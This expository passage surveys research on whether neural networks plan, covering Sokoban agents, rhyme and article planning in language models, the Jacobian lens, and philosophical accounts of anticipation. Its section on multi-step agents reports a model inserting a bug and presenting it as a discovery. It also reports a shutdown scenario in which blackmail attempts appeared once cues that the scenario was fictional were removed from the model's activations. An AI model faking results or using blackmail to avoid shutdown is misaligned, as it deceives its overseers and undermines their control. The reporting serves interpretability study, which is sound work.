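Evaluation is the weakest of the three conditions. Each step slightly reduces the agent's reward, so a planner that compared routes by their consequences should prefer shorter ones, and the agent normally does. Taufeeque and colleagues traced this preference to timing, because short routes usually connect first and the first complete route suppresses the others. They started the network with two partly drawn routes of 13 and seven squares, each two squares short of completion, and it chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares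 short and the shorter one two squares short, it chose the shorter one. The network does detect dead ends, and Bush's agent detected when two boxes were competing for a target, so the agent does reject routes because of where they lead, but it doesn't seem to compare how much reward it would lose on each workable route.

Taufeeque and colleagues nonetheless call their network a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. This description is generous unless optimising includes finding a route that works, even if it isn't the best one. They acknowledge that they can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the player by a single square can change the chosen plan.

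### Other networks and other games

Sokoban is unusually well suited to this network. The network's state has the same layout as the board, and each update mixes information between neighbouring squares, just as a push moves a box to a neighbouring square. Boxes and targets also give a search clear starting points at both ends, which few other problems offer. In Guez's comparison, a recurrent network with the same number of layers and repeats but no grid solved only 74% of levels, which gives some indication of how much the layout matters.

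A network without a grid might still plan, but its plans would be harder to find by probing one square at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that other designs may learn a different algorithm. They found the same kinds of channels and weight patterns in four more networks, but all four had the same design and played the same game. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different design, a ResNet, which is standard in image processing. They also report preliminary probing results from a simplified Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

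In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and Bush's research question, but not Bush's paper or web access. On average, the teams recovered 8.33 of the paper's 11 main findings. They did better at probing than at interventions, and they did not discover that the agent searches from both ends. This is encouraging but is not an independent replication, because it used the same set-up, Chung is an author of both papers, and the language models behind the research agents may have been trained on the original paper. But other research systems running some of the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings, so memory of the paper can't be the whole explanation.

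Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found signs that a strong chess network looks a few moves ahead internally. Bush and colleagues point out that this work did not investigate a wider capacity to plan. An agent can look ahead by letting one likely future affect its current move, without generating alternatives and rejecting those that fail. In chess, every second move in that future is also the opponent's, so the agent can only predict it, and only the agent's own moves could be ones it intends to make.

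## Plans inside language models

The Sokoban agent's rewards often depended on moves it had made much earlier, so training favoured looking ahead. Language models are first trained on a narrower task, predicting the next token in a text. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that actually follows. The score at each position depends only on that token, so it isn't obvious why a model trained this way would plan.

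### What next-word training rewards

One reason it might is that the right next word can depend on a later one. Hanna and Ameisen use the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". Suppose the model expects an article and then "accountant" (70%), "bookkeeper" (20%) or "auditor" (10%). The probability of "an" is then

*P*(an) = Σ *P*(noun) × *P*(an | noun) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.8.

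A model that never looked past the article would choose between "a" and "an" by how common each is, and would usually pick "a". Looking ahead improves its score on the next word, but doesn't require it to choose a noun. After "an", both "accountant" and "auditor" are still possible, with probabilities of 87.5% and 12.5%.

Training can also change what a language model computes at one word to improve its prediction of a later word. When the model predicts the tenth word of a sentence badly, the training procedure traces the error back through all the activations that contributed to the prediction, including the attention keys and values at the third word.

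Even so, an early computation that helps later may not exist for that purpose. Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine raised this issue in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024). A model may compute something at the third word because the result will help at the tenth, or it may compute it to predict the fourth word and then reuse it at the tenth. For example, a representation of war computed after "The soldier marched" to predict the next few words may still help a line later, without any foresight.

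This distinction is independent of Hanna and Ameisen's forward condition (the representation causes the later word) and backward condition (it also shapes the words before it to fit). A representation of "accountant" that leads to "an" meets both conditions, but it also helps to predict the next word, so the model may have learned to compute it for that reason alone. Conversely, a model could compute a rhyme sound purely for later use and not use it until the end of the line, in which case the sound wouldn't shape any of the earlier words.

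There are also reasons to expect little planning. While a model is trained to predict text, it always continues from the correct text and never from its own guesses. If it guesses "a" where the text has "an accountant", it is penalized slightly for that word, but it then sees the correct "an", which makes "accountant" easy to predict. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan, and that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output may face more pressure. They also suspect that backward planning is hard to learn, because a model has to learn how each kind of later word constrains the words before it.

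### The rabbit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, March 2025) describes an experiment that most later work on this question starts from. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have written sensible words one at a time and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have picked "rabbit" first and written towards it.

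*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Anthropic researchers found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead.

The most informative result is that the model also rewrote the words before the rhyme. If it had only swapped one rhyme for another, it would have written "like a starving habit", which makes little sense. It wrote "a powerful habit" instead, so the activity at the line break seems to have shaped the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. The model also had two candidate rhymes active at once, but this doesn't show that it compared where each would lead, as Bush and colleagues' definition of planning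 requires.

A single example can't show how often a model does this. Claude's weights are also private, so outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment. Later studies therefore used open models.

### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They started with tasks that require planning only one word ahead. The models had to choose between "a" and "an", between "is" and "are" in sums such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" (the answer, 1, takes "is"), and between Spanish articles, which depend on the gender of the noun that follows.

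All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest also wrote "a" where "an" was correct. Among the middle sizes, larger models did better, but only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. The smaller models made errors even though they could work out the later word. In the dog example, they could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

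To find out what the successful models were doing, the researchers traced how sparse features influenced each other. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". They activated other features that promote "a" or "an", which raised the probability of "an". The "accountant" features seemed to represent the word wherever it was relevant, like the "bread" feature described earlier, and were not specific to planning. They count as part of a plan here because they affected the choice of article.

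The researchers then set the planning features to zero in cases where a model had correctly written "an", and it did worse. When they multiplied the features by five in cases where it had wrongly written "a", it did much better, but multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the default and a model can get it right without looking ahead.

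Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" feature raises "an" directly. This could happen because the two words often occur together and the network may have given them similar directions. They changed the planning features while holding all the others at their normal values. Zeroing the planning features now did less harm, and multiplying them hurt as often as it helped, so most of the effect must pass through the features in between. The model could also be treating "an accountant" as one long word and starting it at the beginning, though that is much less plausible for "is 1 dog".

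The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had some of the same mechanism. Multiplying the activations of their planning features also improved their answers, and far fewer of these features were active when the models failed on "an" than when they succeeded. The results for Spanish articles were weaker. Together, the English tasks are good evidence of backward planning, but only over the shortest distance at which it can occur.

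### Rhyming without preparing the line

A couplet is a harder test of planning, since the rhyme is usually several words away. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines on 43 topics and had each model write the second line. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

The larger models' features showed a different pattern from the rabbit example. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model showed little sign of a plan as it began the second line. Partway through, features for being near the end of a line of poetry became active. These made the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the "-ayed" sound, and the second line ended "where the shadows laid". The model seems to have retrieved the sound when it was about to need it.

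The researchers tested whether the stored sound caused the rhyme by steering the models at the end of the first line. They multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and added the features for another couplet's sound at seven times their usual strength. In the larger models, about 40% of the second lines then rhymed with the new sound. This effect is substantial, since these models rhymed only about 60% of the time without steering, and it meets the forward condition.

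The steered lines also had different words in the middle. As the examples "a powerful" and "like a starving" illustrate, such a change suggests backward planning only if the new words suit the new ending better. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen cut the last word from each original and steered line, then had the model finish both while they steered it towards the new rhyme. Lines written for the new rhyme should have led to it more often, but both kinds led to it about equally often. Without steering, the model finished the cut steered lines with the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases.

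These models kept track of the rhyme but did not shape the rest of the line to lead to it. There were exceptions over short distances. In a few couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had a feature for a word such as "night" active before it wrote "in the night". When the researchers added such features while models continued simple stories, the larger models sometimes produced whole fitting phrases, such as "had a recurring dream", but only in a small minority of cases, and the result depended on how strongly the features were added.

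### Where the rhyme is stored

The "rabbit" features were active at the line break, while Qwen3 seems to go back to the first line. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested this difference directly in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

The study began with linear probes. A probe could often use the activations at the line break to predict the word that would end the next line, on average eight tokens later. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Probes also did better at the line break than at the position after it, and this advantage grew with model size. In the Gemma-3 family, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. On this evidence alone, the largest models in all three families would seem to plan their rhymes at the line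 break.

Patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui used pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, either at that last word or at the line break. If the second line then ended in "appear", the copied activations had carried the rhyme. The table gives the percentage of second lines that used the rhyme from the other prompt when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at every layer.

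| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model used information at the line break to choose its rhyme. Patching one layer at a time showed that the last word of the first line controlled the rhyme up to about layer 30 of 62. After that, the line break controlled it, and a patch there at a single layer changed the rhyme in up to 63% of cases. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads, the units that move information between positions. Changing only what those five heads carried from the last word to the line break changed the rhyme 57% of the time, while doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

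For the other models, this is a clear case of a probe finding information that the network doesn't use at that position. The information is less necessary there because the first line's last word stays in the key-value cache, and the model can attend to it when producing the rhyme.

The patching used only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate for Gemma varied from 40% to 90% between them. But steering with ten rhyme sounds showed the same difference between the models, so the choice of pairs is unlikely to explain it. The prompts already contained the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and the researchers scored only the rhyme, so the experiment doesn't test whether Gemma prepares the words in between. Gemma could be storing only a sound to match at the line break, rather than a particular word.

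### Planning and improvising in code

Nainani and colleagues wanted a test that would work for any text. They count a feature as part of a plan for a later word if it meets two criteria. First, the later word must be among the words that the feature most directly promotes. Second, suppressing the feature must change the next token, change at least one token on the way to the later word, and remove the later word from the output.

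They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, an older and much smaller model than Claude. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes well, but no features met both criteria. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last word, where other features, for sounds like "et" and for compulsion ("had to grab"), together selected it. The finished couplet is poor evidence of whether a model planned, because the same prompt can lead to a similar rhyme with or without a plan.

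The model behaved less uniformly on 60 short programming problems that it could solve. The test classed 13 solutions as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the rest undecided. In one planned case, the model had to sort pairs by their second element. It wrote "sorted(marks", a comma, and then an instruction ending in "x[1]", which picks out the second element because Python counts from zero. The comma is useful only if something follows it, much as "an" is right only before certain nouns. When the researchers suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

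Another of their cases shows that the criteria can wrongly identify a feature as planning. The task was to compute a tetrahedral number, and the model wrote a formula containing (*n* + 2). The earliest feature that Nainani and colleagues identify as planning this "2" is at the word "find" in the prompt, when the network has processed only a standard opening that ends in "Write a function to find". Attention can't reach later text, so the network has no information yet about which formula it will need. The feature promotes "2", and suppressing it changes the program, but it can't be a plan for this formula. This objection doesn't apply to the sorting case, where the features appear after the model has processed the whole task, but the count of 13 may still be too high.

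The researchers also tested the model's *base* version, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. It solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only seven of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral problem, its features for "2" and for a minus sign led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign feature, the model wrote the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction training improves the choice between plans but doesn't create the ability to form them. This conclusion is plausible but tentative, because the study used so few problems and there are doubts about its criteria.

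### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, who worked on the rabbit experiment, has since worked on a more general way to read what a model may be about to say, called the *Jacobian lens*. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), where they apply it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The method starts from a simple question about cause and effect. If we nudge an activation slightly in the middle of the network, how does the last layer change, at the same position and at every later one? The full list of these sensitivities is called a Jacobian. It varies with the text, so the researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 passages:

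*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer *l*, position *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*.

To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by *J*ₗ and apply the step that normally turns the last layer's state into word probabilities. This produces a ranked list of words that such an activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later. Averaging over many texts matters because the same activation can have unusual effects in a particular sentence. For example, in a question about the number of legs on a spider, a "spider" activation leads to "8". Averaging preserves the activation's most consistent effect, which is to make the model more likely to say "spider".

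The logit lens skips the multiplication by *J*ₗ, which amounts to assuming that the middle layers represent information the same way as the last one. The two methods agree near the end of the network, but the Jacobian lens finds readable words in earlier layers where the logit lens mostly gives noise. On couplets, the Jacobian lens was also considerably better at identifying the upcoming rhyme.

Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction under the lens, so researchers can also use the lens to edit activations. To swap two words, they measure how much of an activation lies along each word's direction, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest unchanged. An activation with 5 units of "fight" and 1 of "light" ends up with 1 of "fight" and 5 of "light". When a question has a hidden middle step, swapping the word for that step often changes the answer to match. For example, replacing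 "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 legs to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

### Swapping the rhyme

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they replaced "fight" with "light" at every position, the line ended in "morning light" instead. The new rhyme is unsurprising because the replacement included the last position. The change from "coming" to "morning" is more interesting because it came before the rhyme and suits it.

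This looks like backward planning, as in the rabbit experiment, but again it is one example. It could also be simple association, the objection Hanna and Ameisen tested for with "an accountant". "Morning" and "light" often go together, so adding "light" to the activations might make "morning" more likely without the model setting up the rhyme. A good check would be to give an unmodified model the altered line without its last word and see whether it predicts "light". Running that check on a few hundred couplets would also show how often the effect occurs.

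### Computing what the next word doesn't need

Another experiment is relevant to the difference between computing for the present and computing for later. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on the value of 3² − 2. They read the activations in the middle of the word "crookedly". The lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, it showed "edly", the text the model had to write next.

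The number seven plays no part in spelling "crookedly", so the network can carry out a calculation that the next word doesn't need in the same pass in which it prepares that word. When the researchers gave the models no instruction about the relevant concepts, the concepts almost never appeared in the lens. When they told the models to think about them, the concepts appeared in a substantial share of trials, and larger models tended to do better. Telling the models to *ignore* a concept made it appear more often than saying nothing, but less often than telling them to think about it.

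The sums show that a model can hold something besides its next word, but not that it does so because it will need that information later. A comparison between two versions of Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to showing this. A user writes that they have taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that all their pain is gone. Before the message ends, the lens shows "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the finished model. It shows "safe" when the dose is a normal 1,000 milligrams. In the base version, the lens shows words like "pain" and "feels" for both doses.

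This fits how the models are trained. The base model has to predict the user's next words, and a safety warning is little help with that. After training as an assistant, the model no longer has to predict what users write, so it can use those positions to prepare its reply. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern in nine messages that mentioned a bereavement, where words of sympathy appeared earlier in the assistant model than in the base model. They only read the activations in these tests, so the reply may not depend on the early assessment. But the assessment is hard to explain as a by-product of predicting the user's next word.

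### Changing what the model says it thought of

The exchanges can also change a model's answer about its own choice. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they exchanged "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, the exchanges brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

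They then tested whether the exchange depended on the lens directions or would work with any representation of a sport. For each concept, they recorded the activations produced by a request such as "Tell me about soccer" and split the vector into a part that a few lens directions could account for and a remainder. The first part made up only 6–7% of the variation, but exchanging it brought the new item into the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The item the model says it has thought of thus depends on a small part of what the network represents about the concept.

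The experiment can't show when the model chose soccer, because the lens reading comes from just before the answer and the exchange covers every position. Like the Hangman host without notes, the model may have picked a sport only when it had to name one. To test whether it had chosen soccer earlier and then reported that choice, a better experiment would exchange the two sports only at positions well before the question and leave the activations near the answer untouched.

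### Why the results differ

Six results on rhyming couplets now stand side by side, and they don't agree.

| Model | Source | Can a change to the activations redirect the rhyme? | Do earlier words suit the new rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | Yes, at the line break | Yes, in the published example |
| Gemma-2-2B | Nainani and colleagues | Only at the last word | No |
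| Qwen-3 14B | Hanna and Ameisen | Yes, at the end of the first line | No better than before |
| Gemma-3 27B | Ma and Rui | Yes, at the line break | Not tested |
| Llama-3 70B | Ma and Rui | Yes, but only at the first line's last word | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gurnee and colleagues | Yes, with a change at every position | Yes, in the published example |

Model size partly explains these differences. The smallest model improvised, and within the Qwen-3 family planning improved steadily with size. But the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model uses the line break, while the larger 70-billion-parameter Llama model doesn't. Ma and Rui don't know whether this is due to Gemma's design or its training.

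The researchers also asked different questions. Both positive answers in the last column come from single examples, while Hanna and Ameisen's negative one is an average over many couplets. Qwen-3 might well sometimes write a line as neat as "a powerful habit", and Claude might often fail to, so the difference between the models could be much smaller than it looks. No one has yet run the same test on both.

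The tools can also miss plans. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for identifying rhyme features found only some of them, so their steering may have left part of the original plan in place. Gurnee and colleagues showed that the Jacobian lens can miss information a model is using. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text and break its lines at the right width, which requires it to track their length. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, and exchanging numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, the numbers appeared, and the same exchange changed the answer from 46 to 65. The lens could likewise miss well-practised preparation for a later word.

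Hanna and Ameisen suspect that a model learns to plan separately for each kind of task, rather than acquiring a general planning ability. It would start with tasks that are common in its training text and where errors add most to its training loss. This fits a model that plans for "an accountant" but not for a couplet, and one that plans in some programs and improvises in others. If they are right, a result on one task is weak evidence about other tasks, even in the same model.

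### Plans over many actions

A language model working as an agent may take dozens of actions, such as searching files, editing code and sending messages. The rhyme experiments cover only a single line of verse, and none of these studies shows that a model has an internal, structured plan for a long series of actions.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a controlled test on a single action. They showed a model a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these reversed the choice in both directions. The model seems to represent a strategy and act on it, but the strategy covers only one letter of output.

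The examples from longer tasks are more lifelike and harder to interpret. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program and inserted one of its own to present as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" where the model changed its approach and "fake" as it wrote the word "add", before its text contained any word for deception. This suggests that the model represented the deceptive nature of the action early, but doesn't show that it had worked out later steps, such as how to present the invented bug.

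Words in the lens may not correspond to anything the model goes on to do. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 handled a company's email and learned both that an executive was having an affair and that he meant to shut the model down. The lens showed "leverage" and parts of "blackmail" before the model replied, yet it attempted blackmail in none of 180 ordinary runs. It may have represented the option and rejected it, or merely recognised what kind of story it was in. (The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed such words from the activations, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.)

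The lens is also a poor tool for finding a structured plan. It gives a list of single words without showing how they relate, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent intended to read a file, edit it and then run a test, the lens might show "read", "edit" and "test" but not their order or what each applied to. The lens could give the same list for an agent that intended to run the test first.

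A language model agent may not need to hold its whole plan in its activations, because it can write the plan down. Gurnee and colleagues found some support for this when they removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position while Sonnet 4.5 solved maths problems. The model's performance fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. They suggest that writing down intermediate results leaves the network with less to carry internally. An agent could write down a long plan in the same way and keep little more than the next step in its activations at any moment.

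## Accounts of prediction and action that need no represented plan

Some philosophers and psychologists think a system doesn't need to represent a plan, because its connections to its surroundings can make it act in the right place at the right time. Their examples are mostly machines and people, but the argument applies equally to a neural network that seems to plan.

### The governor

Tim van Gelder's "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995) takes as its example the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms rise, and a linkage partly closes the throttle valve, so the engine gets less steam. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

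A computer could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with a target, calculating a correction and moving the valve. Each step would use a number that stands for something. Van Gelder argues that Watt's governor has no such steps. Its arm angle θ changes according to

θ″ = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r*θ′,

where ω is the engine's speed, *n* the gearing, *g* gravity, *l* the arm length and *r* friction. The engine's speed affects the arms, and the arms affect the engine's speed through the valve, both at every moment. Van Gelder thinks "representation" is too crude a word for this relationship.

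At a steady speed the arms stop rising or falling, and the equation reduces to cos θ = *g*/(*l*(*n*ω)²). With arms half a metre long, a spindle turning at 5 radians per second holds them at about 38°, and one turning at 7 radians per second holds them at about 66°. An observer could then work out the speed from the angle. But if the speed jumps from 5 to 7, the arms take time to rise, so for a moment they are still at 38°.

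William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that representations stand in for things outside the system, and that the arm angle stands in for the engine's speed. Bechtel has a good case by Harding's three conditions. The angle carries information about the speed, the valve uses that information, and the angle can be wrong. If rust holds the arms down while the engine races, the valve stays open, and freeing the arms corrects the mistake. Ramsey could still call the arms a relay, like the stored bit in the T-maze.

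This disagreement matters less for plans, because even if the angle represents a speed, it is the engine's speed now or a moment ago. Nothing in the governor represents the engine's speed a minute from now, yet the governor can keep the engine steady all day. So behaving well for a long time is not evidence of a represented plan.

### Catching a ball

The governor only has to keep an engine's speed steady, whereas a baseball outfielder has to reach the place where a ball will land. The physicist Seville Chapman showed in 1968 that the outfielder can do this without predicting the landing point.

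Suppose the ball leaves the bat with a forward speed of 20 metres per second and the same upward speed. If we ignore air resistance and round gravity to 10 metres per second squared, it lands four seconds later, 80 metres away. The fielder watches how steeply they look up at the ball. The table gives the tangent of that angle, which is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder, for fielders standing in three places.

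| Seconds after the hit | Standing at 70 m | Standing at 80 m | Standing at 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

For a fielder in the right place, the tangent rises at a constant rate. The rise speeds up for a fielder who is too close and slows down for one who is too far away. If the ball lands at time *T*, its height at time *t* is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) and its distance from the landing place is *v*(*T* − *t*), where *v* is its forward speed. Dividing the height by the distance cancels the landing time and gives a tangent of *gt*/(2*v*), which is proportional to *t*.

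A fielder can catch a fly ball by running backwards when the tangent of the ball's elevation angle increases at a rising rate, and forwards when it increases at a falling rate. A fielder who keeps that rate steady while running will reach the ball as it comes down, without ever knowing where or when it would land. Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed skilled fielders in the 1990s and found that the fielders ran at speeds that kept the tangent's acceleration close to zero.

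The method works only while the fielder can see the ball. A fielder who turns away, runs to a spot and looks up again must be relying on something else.

### Strong anticipation

Nigel Stepp and Michael Turvey gave this idea a general form in "On Strong Anticipation" (2010), using a distinction from Daniel Dubois. *Weak anticipation* relies on a model of the environment, while *strong anticipation* comes from lawful regularities that connect a system with its environment. "The ADaptation and Anticipation Model (ADAM) of sensorimotor synchronization" explains that a strongly anticipating system keeps certain relationships stable, and its future states follow without active prediction. The fielder fits this description well.

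*Delayed feedback embedded in perception-action coordination cycles results in anticipation behavior* says a major drawback of the weak theory is that it can't explain how some lasers and electronic circuits anticipate, since these can't make inferences. This is a drawback only if the theory is meant to cover all anticipation. The laser example can show that anticipation doesn't require inference, but not that a person tapping along to music makes no inferences.

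### How one system can run ahead of another

The physicist Henning Voss described the effect behind these lasers and circuits in 2000. Take two quantities, *x* and *y*:

*x*′(*t*) = −*ax*(*t*) + *f*(*x*(*t* − *d*))

*y*′(*t*) = −*ay*(*t*) + *f*(*x*(*t*)).

Both *x* and *y* fade at a positive rate *a*, and each receives a push. The push on *x* depends on its own value *d* seconds ago, while the push on *y* depends on the current value of *x*. Some choices of *f* make *x* chaotic, which means that tiny differences grow until the distant future of *x* is practically unpredictable.

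To compare *x* now with *y* as it was *d* seconds ago, let *e*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − *d*). Moving the second equation back by *d* gives

*y*′(*t* − *d*) = −*ay*(*t* − *d*) + *f*(*x*(*t* − *d*)).

Its last term is identical to the last term in the equation for *x*. When we subtract one equation from the other, these terms cancel and leave

*e*′(*t*) = −*ae*(*t*), so *e*(*t*) = *e*(0) × exp(−*at*).

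The difference decays to zero whatever *f* is. If *a* is 1 per second, a starting difference of 10 shrinks to about 0.07 in five seconds. From then on *y*(*t*) is almost exactly *x*(*t* + *d*), so if *d* is two seconds, *y* runs two seconds ahead of *x*. *Anticipated synchronization in systems with distributed delay* (2026) cites laboratory demonstrations with chaotic semiconductor lasers.

The pushes that *x* will receive over the next *d* seconds depend only on values it has already had. They reach *y* immediately and *x* after a delay, so *y* runs ahead of *x*. In the same way, if you watch a match live while your neighbour's broadcast runs two seconds late, you will cheer each goal before your neighbour does without having predicted it. *Dynamical mechanism of anticipating synchronization in excitable systems* notes that people often find *y*'s lead counterintuitive, because *y* seems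 to predict something unpredictable.

If the push takes *c* seconds to reach *y*, *y* runs ahead of *x* by *d* − *c* seconds, or lags behind if *c* is larger than *d*. *Anticipated synchronization in coupled chaotic maps with delays* gives the same condition for systems that change in discrete steps. The same mechanism produces both the lead and the lag, and nobody would call a lagging *y* a forecast.

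*y* also cannot anticipate a change in *x* before the cause of that change has occurred. If someone disturbs *x* at noon, *y* does not react beforehand. It can anticipate only the later effects of the disturbance, which arise because *x* responds to its own past states.

Still, the value of *y* carries information about the future of *x*. An engineer could connect *y* to an alarm that warns people before *x* gets dangerously high. The alarm would use this information and could be wrong, for instance if someone pushed *x* down just after it sounded. By Harding's conditions, *y* would now represent the future of *x*, although its equation hasn't changed. In Voss's original pair, nothing uses the fact that *y* is ahead, so there is no reason to call *y* a forecast.

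Voss also described an arrangement that looks more like prediction:

*x*′(*t*) = *F*(*x*(*t*))

*y*′(*t*) = *F*(*y*(*t*)) + *K*(*x*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − *d*)).

Here *y* follows a complete copy of the law that governs *x*, with a correction of strength *K* based on comparing *x* with the value of *y* *d* seconds earlier. *Anticipated synchronization* calls the mechanism in this case "much more elusive". A critic could reasonably call *y* a model that corrects its own errors, so this version is less useful to someone who wants to explain anticipation without models.

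### A state made of predictions

Some agents' states consist only of predictions. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman et al., 2001) replaces the probabilities in a belief state with probabilities of future observations, given certain actions. It shows that the number of predictions needed never exceeds the number of hidden states in the smallest standard model of the same system.

In the noisy T-maze, each flash has an 80% chance of being on the reward's side. Let *p* be the probability that the next flash will be on the left if the agent walks on. It starts at 0.5, and the agent updates it by two rules:

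after a left flash, *p* becomes (*p* − 0.16)/*p*;

after a right flash, *p* becomes 0.16/(1 − *p*).

The 0.16 is 0.8 × 0.2, the probability of two opposite flashes in a given order, wherever the reward is. After one left flash *p* is 0.68, after two it is about 0.76, and a right flash then brings it back to 0.68. At the junction, the agent should turn left if *p* is above 0.5. The rules don't include the reward's location or the earlier flashes.

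An agent whose states are predictions of what it would observe doesn't need a picture of a hidden world or a record of its past, which seems to help the nonrepresentational case. But these states are about the future. A prediction of what the agent would see if it walked on can be wrong, and it concerns an action the agent may never take. On balance, such states weaken the claim that an agent can do without representations, but not the narrower claim that it can do without a plan, since an agent can predict what it would see on the left without intending to go there.

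Calling the agent's stored number a "prediction" is also partly the designer's choice. A value of 0.68 for the next flash corresponds to a probability of 0.8 that the reward is on the left, so a probe could read either from the same number. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could teach the agent a signal that the remaining flashes will be only 60% reliable. The probability that the reward is on the left would still be 0.8, but the correct prediction for the next flash would fall to 0.56. If the stored number changed to match, it was probably a prediction about flashes.

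### Tasks that seem to need representations

The governor and the fielder respond to things that are present throughout the task. In *Doing without representing?*, Clark and Toribio (1994) argue that other tasks are *representation-hungry*. Some of these require an agent to respond to things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, such as the outcome of a move it decides not to make. Others require it to treat physically dissimilar things alike, such as all things that are valuable.

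A dynamical theorist can reply that an absent thing may still have present effects. The light in the T-maze has gone out by the time the agent reaches the junction, but it changed something in the agent or made the agent walk closer to the left wall. That change can connect the agent to the light. Whether the change has content is the same dispute as the one about covariation.

Possibilities that never occur are harder to explain this way. A route that an agent considers and rejects is never taken, so it has no effects. The Sokoban agent first formed some routes that would have left a box stuck, then replaced them. Its activations were connected to the board but not to a stuck box, because no box ever got stuck. A dynamical theorist can describe how the board produced those activations, but still has to explain why they changed in the way a route with that flaw should be corrected.

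Even so, Clark and Toribio's argument shows only that we know of no other good explanation for how some of these tasks are done. There may be one that no one has found yet, so the argument doesn't prove that the tasks require representations.

### The world-model theorem

A mathematical proof would be more decisive, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind offer one in *General agents contain world models*. They argue against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's claim that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent can act well without building an internal one.

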